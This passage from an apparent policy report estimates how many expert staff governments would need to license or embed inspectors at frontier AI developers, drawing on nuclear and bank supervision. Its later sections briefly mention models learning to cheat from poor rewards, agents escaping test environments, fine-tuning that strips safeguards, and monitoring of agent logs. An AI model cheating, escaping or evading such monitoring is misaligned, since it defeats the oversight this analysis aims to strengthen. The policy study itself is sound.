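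Newcomers can also build on other companies' work. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, which avoids some of the cost of discovering how to produce those answers. Starting from an open-weight model saves even more, because the newcomer downloads a finished model and pays only for further training. Whether the EU's rules then apply to the newcomer depends on how much it changes the model. Small models can also improve fast. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out.

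High costs don't guarantee a small number of frontier developers either, because investors may fund many competitors. In Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario, the largest cluster of chips costs about $1 trillion in 2030, but investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and fund so many developers that more than 50 models that year come within a factor of ten of the largest. In the conservative scenario, AI progress is disappointing and only one or two developers keep spending at the top level, so just three models a year come close to the largest.

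Caputo expects disappointment to have the opposite effect, at least if it is with pre-training. Leading models learn from roughly 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and one estimate puts the world's stock at about 300 trillion. If larger training runs stop producing better models because good data is running out, the leaders can no longer stay ahead by outspending their rivals, and the rivals catch up. He and Epoch AI disagree about whether more spending will continue to produce better models. Belfield's argument also depends on this, and he acknowledges that failing scaling laws, better algorithms and training spread across many sites would undermine it.

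The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that the leading group will stay small. Three companies make the strongest public models and are still improving them quickly. The evidence does not suggest that the number of developers a few months behind them will also stay small.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Ordinary progress can quickly carry developers over a fixed threshold, such as the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In 2023, only four models had passed it, all of them close to the best in the world. By the end of 2026, a model just above it could be far behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such a broad threshold would draw officials' attention away from the most dangerous systems.

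A moving threshold avoids this. The regulator could cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest so far, and update the threshold every three months. According to Epoch AI, training compute at the frontier has grown about 4.6-fold a year, so a model at the threshold would be about 18 months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's database uses a simpler moving definition, which counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Under such a rule, the regulator would always know roughly how many models to expect.

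A moving threshold can exclude models that are still dangerous. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train its model that can break into a water utility. The largest model at the time used 10<sup>27</sup>, so the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> and Larkfield is covered. A year later the largest model has used 4.6 × 10<sup>27</sup>, and the threshold has risen to 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If a second company now trains a model with the same compute and the same ability to attack water utilities as Larkfield's, the rule doesn't cover it.

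Kumar and Manning write that the choice of threshold depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. Both kinds of risk exist. A new ability is most dangerous when nobody has prepared for it, and a moving threshold directs officials to the models most likely to have new abilities. Defenders may have secured the water utilities by the time a second company's model can attack them. If they haven't, or if the danger is a biological weapon against which there is little defence, the second company deserves as much attention as the first.

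A moving threshold is also hard for developers to apply, because they can't tell whether they are within a factor of ten of the largest model if a rival keeps that model's compute secret. The regulator would have to collect the figures and announce the threshold itself.

### Raising the line and preparing for more developers

In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models write that they assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the threshold for coverage may soon capture far more than the most advanced models. They want the Commission to raise it or add criteria based on what models can do. They also want a quick way for developers to show that a model shouldn't be covered, and a public commitment to enforce the rules only against risks specific to the frontier.

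Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany had pressed the Commission to use its power to amend the threshold, partly to spare their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But as of April the Commission had not committed to a change. Its enforcement powers took effect in August.

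California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). These updates take effect only if lawmakers act on them. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to plan for replacing the metric as well as the threshold, for example by counting a model's users instead of its training compute.

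A government can treat developers above the line differently. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models, along with a larger regulator. If the illustrative regulator from earlier closely oversaw six developers instead of seven, it would have 36,000 hours a year left, enough to read the filings of another 72 developers at 500 hours each. That would cover all 60 developers in the rough estimate for 2028, though officials would know very little about most of them.

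The regulator would then need a way to notice when one of the 72 had built something dangerous. It could move a developer into the top tier whenever testing found a dangerous ability in the developer's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for them. Officials could run the tests themselves, but that would use up the hours the lighter tier was supposed to save.

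Caputo's proposals are for a world in which compute no longer identifies the leading developers. He recommends more transparency from developers, more capacity in government, and monitoring of other inputs, such as data, new algorithms and the compute used to run models. These would help officials find new developers, but only if someone is assigned to look. The chairs of the EU code complain that nobody at the AI Office has the job of following what happens at the frontier, because its few experts are always working to urgent deadlines. They propose a small unit to do this.

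If dangerous abilities spread to a manageable number of firms behind the frontier, Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a second set of company-based rules for those firms, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. If it didn't, governments might be tempted to restrict who may possess a powerful model. They regard such restrictions as a serious threat to personal liberty and unlikely to work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about heavy spending on defence, such as making power grids and water systems harder to attack, which works against every developer's models, including those of developers the government doesn't know about.

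## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing is especially demanding for a regulator's staff because developers must wait for an official's decision. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023. By mid-2026 the US government was influencing when OpenAI could release its models, under an order that disclaims any power to require licences. How many developers a government can license depends on how long each decision takes and how many decisions each developer needs.

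### The steps of a licensing decision

Suppose Larkfield applies for a licence to sell its model, which can sometimes break into a water utility. This table divides up the 2,000 hours that the earlier calculation allowed for one major decision. The individual figures are guesses, because governments have published little about how many staff hours their model tests take.

| Step | Expert hours | Access officials need |
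|---|---|---|
| Application | 40 | Training compute, first test results, release plans |
| Safety case | 400 | Raw test logs, and the engineers who ran the tests |
| The regulator's own tests | 1,000 | The model with and without its filters, and chips to run it |
| Conditions | 200 | Details of customers, filters and monitoring |
| Approval or refusal | 160 | All of the above, plus legal advice |
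| Later changes | 200 | Notice of each update, with test results |

In the application, Larkfield describes the model and its sales plans, and an official decides whether the model needs a licence. This is quick with a compute threshold but takes longer with a threshold based on ability, because someone has to test the model. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether officials will review its model. She proposes that the government publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, though it could keep its tests secret. Export rules for encryption worked this way for decades, with public limits and classified methods of assessment. Without such a list, a careful developer may submit everything it builds, and officials will spend weeks on harmless models.

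In its safety case, Larkfield might argue that its filters block requests for help attacking a water utility and that its staff would notice any customer who bypassed them. An official who reads only the summary can't tell how hard the company tried to bypass the filters itself. The reviewers need the logs of those attempts, and at least one of them has to know how water utilities control their pumps.

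The regulator's own tests take the most time, partly because rare failures are hard to find. Suppose the unfiltered model breaks into a mock utility once in every 50 attempts. Testers need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a break-in, because 0.98<sup>149</sup> is just under 0.05. If an expert takes two hours to check each attempt, testing for this one danger takes about 300 hours. If the model succeeds once in 500 attempts, testers need about 1,500 attempts and 3,000 hours, more than the whole review allows. Software can do much of the checking, but someone has to make sure it isn't missing anything.

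Outside testers also depend on developers for access. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to probe GPT-4 before its 2023 release, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. METR, a nonprofit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, receives computing credits from labs it works with, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). To avoid this dependence, a regulator would have to buy its own computing power.

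Testing may not settle whether a model should be released. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that government testers and developers might disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to fix it, and that even agreed fixes take time. De Mooy wants officials to then choose from a closed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length while more evidence comes in, or restriction under a named legal power. She would require written reasons for each and allow an appeal to another authority. Reasons and appeals take up staff time, but they also force officials to work out what they think the danger is. Conditions add more work because someone has to check that they are met, for example that only vetted customers use the model.

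A licence covers the model as it was when approved, so the law has to define which later changes are large enough to need a new review. De Mooy adds that some risks come from groups of models that pass work to one another, and officials who license models one at a time could approve every model in such a group without examining the group as a whole.

### Reviews by the Trump administration in 2026

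In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the Brennan Center reports that Trump rejected it for fear of stifling innovation. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that ordinary customers may wait longer than 30 days, because the partner stage usually comes before a public release.

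Formally, developers take part voluntarily. One clause states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, and the order cites no statute that could support it. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, courts would immediately block a permit system that lacked plausible statutory backing.

The administration soon used a different power, export controls. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw the models from public use, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over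 security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this de facto licensing. It argues that OpenAI agreed after seeing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product is hard to refuse. In September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and said it was voluntarily giving the government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

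Outsiders know little about the work behind these decisions. The NSA has a leading role. In August, its deputy director said the agency wants access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. By May, CAISI (as CAISSI was then called) also had testing agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hatheway. But De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments. Officials finished the framework for reviews in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

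Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the delays made anyone safer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and called its approval system "almost vibes-based". Both judgements date from June, and the framework may have brought some order since then.

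The secrecy also favours established companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers have read the framework, while the White House largely left open-source developers out. A newcomer can't design a model to meet requirements it hasn't seen. Secret criteria may therefore help keep the number of developers small, whether or not the newcomers are dangerous.

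### The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft bill

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would write approval before release into law, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations. Independent verification organisations, a type of third-party auditor, would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues explain that stronger state laws would remain in force. A rival bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also relies on these organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The other rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release.

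Outside testers would do much of the 1,000 hours of testing, the largest item in Larkfield's review. Officials would still have to decide whether to approve the model and to notice if the testers had used a mock utility that was unrealistically hard to break into. The MONITOR Act would therefore reduce the number of experts the government needs, but the remaining experts would have to be skilled enough to find flaws in the testers' work.

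Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would put the burden of proof on the government instead. Under the draft, which Politico published in October, a developer may release its model unless the Commerce Department persuades a federal court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them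 or define what makes a model safe.

If the regulator were short of staff, the MONITOR Act would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, because all of them would have to wait for officials to catch up. Anthropic's draft would let models go on sale in the meantime, including some dangerous ones. Court cases would be rare, but each would take a great deal of expert time, and officials would still have to examine the other models to know which to challenge. They might lose even with good evidence, such as Larkfield's tests, which show that somebody could misuse its model but not that anybody is about to.

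Still, Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. The government had shut down its models for 19 days without publishing criteria, and a court would have demanded reasons. The US Constitution may also limit licensing. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting open release or access through a developer's interface would be a prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it takes place. They think free-speech law probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself and bear the burden of proof. If judges treated AI models like films, a licensing law would need similar protections.

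The Center for American Progress suggests a compromise in which the president could temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. This would give officials time to prepare a case while the model was off the market. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's wording on state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

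### How a few firms create many decisions

Google released the first of its Gemini 4 models, Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Another, Carbon, followed on October 28 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*). By November 18, when Gemini 4 Neon came out, Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

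That is a new model about every 16 days, or 22 a year if Google kept up that pace. At 2,000 hours for each review, plus 12,000 hours to know the company well, such a developer would take up 56,000 hours of the regulator's time a year. The illustrative 150-person regulator, which had time for seven developers each making six major decisions a year, would have time for only three developers like this. Google may well slow down, and closely related models should be quicker to review than new ones. But a legislator who counts only companies could badly underestimate how many staff the regulator needs.

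One model can also require several decisions. The administration dealt with GPT-5.6 twice, for the limited preview and for the public launch, and in between it had a say in which customers got access. De Mooy puts the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100. If officials spent ten hours vetting each one, that would add 1,000 hours, half as much again as the review of the model.

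A licence for release also leaves the developer's staff free to use the model during the review. Requiring a licence for internal use would prevent this, but the regulator would have many more decisions to make, because developers save intermediate versions of a model during training and employees may try several before the company chooses one to sell.

### Licensing training runs, models or companies

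The workload also depends on what the licence covers. Suppose that each year, each of seven developers starts five large training runs, releases four new models and ships thirty updates. Officials spend 12,000 hours a year learning about each developer, which includes the time needed to review a company licence, and 2,000 hours on each licence of any other kind. The regulator has 180,000 hours available.

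| What needs a licence | Decisions a year | Total hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each large training run | 35 | 154,000 |
| Each new model | 28 | 140,000 |
| Each new model and every update | 238 | 560,000 |
| Each company | 7 | 84,000 |

A licence for a training run lets officials act before a dangerous model exists, which also gives some protection against theft and internal misuse. But the officials have to rely on plans and forecasts. Before training, nobody could have shown them that Larkfield's model would be able to break into a water utility. A developer can also add abilities after training with very little compute. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting substantial later modifications towards its compute threshold, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

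Officials who license a finished model have much better evidence, because they can test it. But if every update needs the same review, the regulator will have three times as much work as it can do. Spending 100 hours on each update instead of 2,000 would reduce the total to 161,000 hours, which the regulator could just manage.

Licensing companies takes the least time. Officials would judge how a company tests its models, protects their weights and decides when to release them, and could withdraw its licence if its standards slipped. That penalty may be too severe to use. De Mooy notes that when the government shut down Anthropic's models in June, businesses that relied on them lost a supplier without warning. Officials might tolerate much misconduct before causing such disruption again, so they would also need smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on new releases.

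### Delays and empty approvals

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a risk consultancy, warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. When releases are frequent, even a short review sets a developer back significantly. Google's Carbon followed Argon by 28 days, so a 30-day review of Argon would still have been under way when Carbon was ready. Delay can also harm security, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help people repair them. Giving the model to trusted defenders first, as Google did, reduces that harm without giving attackers the same access.

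Approval can also become a formality under time pressure. Larkfield's review takes 1,800 hours, not counting later changes, so finishing it within 30 days takes about eleven full-time experts. If three developers submit models in the same week, the regulator needs 33 experts, even if the rest of the year is quiet. If it has only eleven, each model gets a third of the review hours. Officials would probably cut the testing, since it takes the longest, and rely more on the developer's own account.

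De Mooy proposes to limit delays by setting a maximum review period. When it ends, the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Officials couldn't block a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed regulator would in effect approve any model it had no time to examine. Drug reviewers also have deadlines, but missing one doesn't put the drug on the market. A law could use De Mooy's rule for most models and require explicit approval for the few that show dangerous abilities in early tests.

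Risk tiers would save more time. Suppose that 4 of a developer's 22 models a year are substantially new and get the full 2,000-hour review, while the other 18 are variants and get 500 hours each. Overseeing the developer then takes 29,000 hours a year instead of 56,000, and the regulator has time for six such developers instead of three. However, a variant could turn out to be less similar to the earlier model than it looked. Officials could give a few randomly chosen variants a full review to estimate how often the shorter one misses something.

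The third reply is to approve a company's process and let it release models without waiting. The United States has taken a step toward this with its December 31 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. The six companies that agreed to it (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Approving the process removes the queue and suits a company that releases a model every few weeks. But a good process can still fail. With a launch six weeks away, Larkfield's managers might decide that the water-utility result was a fluke and skip the follow-up tests. Unless someone at the company reports it, officials who see only the written process and an annual audit might not find out for months.

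## Inspectors who work on site: nuclear plants, large banks and AI companies

If Larkfield's managers skipped the follow-up tests on their water-utility result, an official who worked in the building could find out that week. For decades, nuclear and bank regulators have kept staff inside the larger firms they oversee. They only visit the thousands of smaller firms they regulate. Their records give some idea of how many people on-site oversight takes and how much it achieves.

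### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

In the early 1970s, US nuclear inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. They spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a study by Congress's audit office, GAO. From 1974 to 1976, the government tried posting inspectors at or near plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then compared several permanent arrangements. According to an NRC decision paper, one option was for inspectors to live near a cluster of plants and divide their time among them. The NRC decided to give each plant its own inspector and sent out the first 20 in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island the next year sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear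 Defenders*.

Even so, the NRC started slowly. It wanted 49 inspectors on site by the end of September 1979 but had 40, partly because it had diverted staff to Three Mile Island. By the end of November it had 57 in place and had chosen another 60, against a target of 157 by the end of September 1980.

Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and in 2022 the NRC had about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. In a typical week they read the control room's logbooks, watch staff test and repair safety equipment, and check that the company has fixed problems it found earlier. They ask employees about safety concerns, and employees can bring allegations to them. They sometimes work nights and weekends, and when something goes wrong they give the agency its first assessment. The public can read their conclusions in quarterly reports, according to the NRC's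 *Resident Inspector Program*.

Specialists from the regional offices also visit. Baseline inspection, the routine checks that every site receives, took about 2,165 hours per site a year in 2000 and about 2,000 by early 2026, according to an NRC commissioner's written vote. The agency grades inspection findings by their importance to safety, from green through white and yellow to red. Serious findings move a reactor into a lower performance category, which brings extra inspections, and a reactor in the lowest of the five categories must shut down, according to NucNet. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category and five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC can therefore keep its extra inspections for a few plants, but an agency would need many more people if most of its firms were in trouble.

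In March 2026 the commissioners voted for changes to inspections. Together with others from 2025 and some still at the proposal stage, these changes cut baseline hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. If the cut fell evenly, a site that had received 2,000 hours would receive about 1,240. Every plant keeps two residents, but they take over some of the visiting specialists' work. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a 175-hour engineering inspection will happen every three years instead of every year. The agency says that plants have become safer and that it can restore inspections if safety declines. But in the same document it also describes a shift of resources from oversight to licensing and tells staff to train regional inspectors for licensing work, so even a well-established inspectorate competes for experts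 with the colleagues who approve new projects.

The NRC also has trouble filling resident inspector posts. It offers a special pay scale and retention bonuses, yet it reported that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, down from nine in 2024. New recruits can't fill gaps quickly because they have two years to qualify as inspectors and apply for resident posts only after that, according to an NRC job advertisement.

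Unlike nuclear plants, licensed users of radioactive materials have no resident inspectors. Thousands of hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms hold these licences, for uses such as cancer treatment and gauges that measure the thickness of steel. State governments oversee most of them under agreements with the NRC. Inspectors usually visit every one to five years, depending on the hazard.

Occasional visits are enough largely because a materials licence limits which substances the holder may possess and how much of each, so the regulator knows roughly how bad an accident could be before anyone visits. An AI regulator would know much less about a small developer. A ten-person company can download an open-weight model only months behind the best, and training can add abilities that nobody has listed on a licence.

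### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

American bank regulators divide their staff in a similar way. The largest banks have permanent teams of examiners who monitor them all year, some from desks inside the bank. More than 4,000 smaller banks get a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are well run and have less than $3 billion in assets. The collapse of a giant bank could cause other banks to fail, while the deposit insurance fund can absorb the failure of a small one.

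Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. Because of this growth, the Federal Reserve moved it to the staff who supervise large banks. The bank failed in March 2023. The next month, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of what the Federal Reserve's supervisors had known.

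Supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems before it failed. In late 2021 they told the bank that its plans for a sudden loss of deposits were inadequate, and in 2022 they criticised its board and its risk management. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled the risk of rising interest rates, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They started work on an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 and were still drafting it when the bank failed. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. At the time, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

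Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had not made it fix the problems they did find. Staff told the reviewers that in the preceding years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Staffing levels also played some part, as the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. But a larger team might only have added to the 31 findings supervisors had already made, without getting the bank to fix the problems.

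This kind of drift is less likely in the nuclear system, because a serious finding leads to more inspections under published criteria. Bank supervisors had to decide each time whether to escalate, and could always wait for more evidence. A law on AI developers could copy the nuclear approach. For example, a developer that had not fixed a serious weakness within 60 days would lose the right to release new models until it had.

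### Proposals for AI companies

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full version of Wills's argument, treats supervision as a last resort. It argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. The paper concludes that frontier developers meet all three conditions.

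Wills expects supervision to start gently, with developers filing regular reports and supervisors asking for more when something worried them. Because supervisors would see inside several companies, they could pass good safety practices from one to another. They would revoke a licence only in an extreme case. They would also learn about new capabilities while these were still secret, and could give hospitals or power companies time to prepare. The government can't pay experts as well as industry does, so it would offer them public service and real decisions to make.

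Silicon Valley Bank is a difficult case for this argument because its supervisors had the information and the discretion to act but still acted too slowly. The NRC's history raises a different doubt. According to the commissioner's vote, the NRC adopted its current system in 2000 partly because critics had called the old one inconsistent and overly subjective. AI supervisors would have to begin with something like the old system, because nobody has agreed on what a safe developer looks like. Wills could fairly answer that a fixed rulebook would be worse. Supervisors could still have discretion about what counts as a problem even if there were deadlines for fixing known ones.

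The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of it on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that, in addition to the tests before internal use and before release, the bill would make models meet government safety standards and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed too dangerous. The government's testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, also lists civil penalties.

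The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. But the government might need all that time. If evaluators took as long to qualify as nuclear inspectors can, people hired on the day the bill passed would still be in training when the measures started. An agency could shorten the training by recruiting experienced testers, most of whom work for AI companies or for the few organisations that test their models.

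*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar system of federal examiners, modelled on those at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, but would deal only with national security and stay out of business decisions. The two are hard to separate at Larkfield, where the launch date is a business decision that also determines whether there is time to repeat the water-utility test.

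Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, wants outside organisations to do the job. In an essay from before the November 2026 midterms, Leicht proposes that a few of their staff work inside each developer at all times. These staff would read the company's Slack channels and logs, eat in the cafeteria and talk to executives. They would investigate if something went wrong, and could call someone in government with the power to step in. They would watch the company rather than individual models, because the most dangerous choices may come long before release, for example in how researchers set up a training run.

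Leicht gives several reasons for not using officials. The government lacks the expertise, and departments are still fighting over who controls AI policy, so a team built in one of them might lose its role if another wins. Developers' staff already know the outside testers, but they would go quiet in a chat channel if people from the National Security Agency joined it. Leicht also thinks that permanently placing government officials inside private companies is too intrusive, and points to China as a warning.

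The weak point of Leicht's scheme is that the evaluators would have no power of their own except to report. Until Congress passed a law, the scheme would depend on the White House asking companies to cooperate and on companies being too cautious to refuse. Leicht calls this objectionable but thinks nothing better is available in time. If the White House did not want to hear bad news, the evaluators would be in a worse position than Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who could at least have issued an order.

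Outside organisations would not remove the shortage of experts either, though they may hire faster than a government department. Leicht says METR is closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research, another testing group, some way behind. Leicht thinks relying on a single organisation would be unreasonable, so several would have to grow quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for testing by government because it could be more independent when there are only about five developers. That argument also applies to embedding.

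### What an embedded evaluator would do

Larkfield's internal documents would be the most useful to an evaluator. She would read the plans for each large training run, the raw results of safety tests and the list of people who can copy the model's weights. She would also read changes to the code that rewards the model during training, since a poorly designed reward can teach it to cheat, and the record of what the company's own AI agents have done, including each time a filter stopped an agent.

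She can't read all of it. Suppose Larkfield's agents complete 100,000 pieces of work a day and she needs ten minutes to check one. In eight hours she can check 48, or about one in 2,000. Software has to pick out the suspicious ones, and she has to test that software, especially if Larkfield supplies it, perhaps by planting examples of bad behaviour to see whether it catches them.

She would attend the meetings where managers decide to start a training run, let staff use a new model or set a release date. When the safety team presented the water-utility result, she would hear the engineers' doubts as well as the conclusion recorded in the minutes. She would also talk privately with staff. Nuclear inspectors receive allegations from plant workers, and an AI engineer who thinks the managers are rushing might find it easier to tell an inspector in the same building than to write to a government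 office.

She would need to report some findings faster than others. If a model were stolen or an agent escaped its test environment, she would need to call the regulator within an hour. She could report a skipped test in a weekly note, with a deadline for Larkfield to run it. The regulator could publish a summary every three months, as the NRC does, without details that would help an attacker or a competitor. Larkfield's managers should see most findings immediately so that they can correct mistakes, but they should not see the names of employees who spoke in confidence.

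### Staff for six developers and for sixty

The NRC has roughly 150 resident inspectors for 95 reactors, many of which share a site. If two evaluators were enough for each AI developer, sixty developers would need only 120, so a large number of sites does not in itself make resident inspection impossible. However, nuclear inspectors work from a detailed manual, and the plants they inspect are fairly similar. Two people could not follow training, testing, security and internal use at an AI company that changes its models every few weeks.

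Suppose instead that a team of eight inspectors works at each developer. One leads the team, two monitor model training, two check the safety tests, one covers security, one monitors how employees use the models, and one handles incidents and staff concerns. The team also needs visiting specialists, such as biologists and water utility experts, to help with major decisions. The table assumes eight specialists per developer, plus a shared staff of 38 who build tests and write standards. It also assumes that evaluators and specialists train for a year and then stay for five, so there is one trainee for every five trained staff in these roles. All of these figures are guesses.

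| Staff | Six developers | Sixty developers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | 48 | 480 |
| Visiting specialists | 48 | 480 |
| Shared tests and standards | 38 | 38 |
| Trainees | 19 | 192 |
| Total | 153 | 1,190 |

Monitoring six developers would therefore take about the entire staff of the 150-person regulator in the earlier capacity formula. At the earlier figure of $400,000 per expert, this would cost about $61 million a year for six developers and $476 million for sixty. As with the earlier estimate for 100 developers, recruiting enough experts would be harder than paying them.

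A regulator could copy bank supervisors and put teams in only six of the sixty companies. If it examined each of the other 54 once a year, and each examination took 800 hours including the write-up, it would need another 27 staff and about five trainees, bringing the total to 185. But examiners would be away from each smaller company for most of the year. A company could train a dangerous model in March and release it to customers by May, with the next examination not due until October. A smaller company could also grow as fast as Silicon Valley Bank did, so the regulator would need a rule for moving companies to the top group, and spare evaluators to send to them.

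### Where the comparison with a reactor breaks down

A nuclear reactor's fuel and control room stay in one place for decades, and an inspector walking around the plant can see a leaking valve. Changes to important equipment take planning and leave paperwork. At an AI developer, an engineer can change how a model learns by editing a few lines of code from home, and the chips that run the code may be in another state. An evaluator would need access to the code to notice that change, even when working at headquarters, and one with full access could notice it from anywhere.

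This makes the legal right to see a company's systems more important than the right to enter its building. It also makes evasion easier. Managers could discuss a risky decision on private phones, or move a project to a foreign subsidiary where the evaluators have no powers. A law can require developers to record certain decisions and to give evaluators access to every project that uses more than a set amount of computing power, wherever it runs. Evaluators could then check whether the projects they know about account for all the computing on the company's bills. This would reveal a large hidden project but probably not a small one, and a small amount of further training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

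AI models also change faster than nuclear plants. Nuclear inspectors can spread their checks over a year because a plant changes little in that time. At Google's pace in the autumn of 2026, a quarterly report on a developer would cover five or six new models. The regulator would need people who could decide within days, or the evaluators would mostly be describing decisions that the company had already carried out.

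Still, working on site has some value. Engineers say things at lunch that they don't put in a test report, and a newcomer learns faster by sitting next to the people who do the work. The cluster arrangement that the NRC considered in the 1970s may suit AI better than it suited nuclear plants. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and Nvidia are within about an hour's drive. One office could house specialists who visit all five companies often without being based at any of them.

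### Capture and rotation

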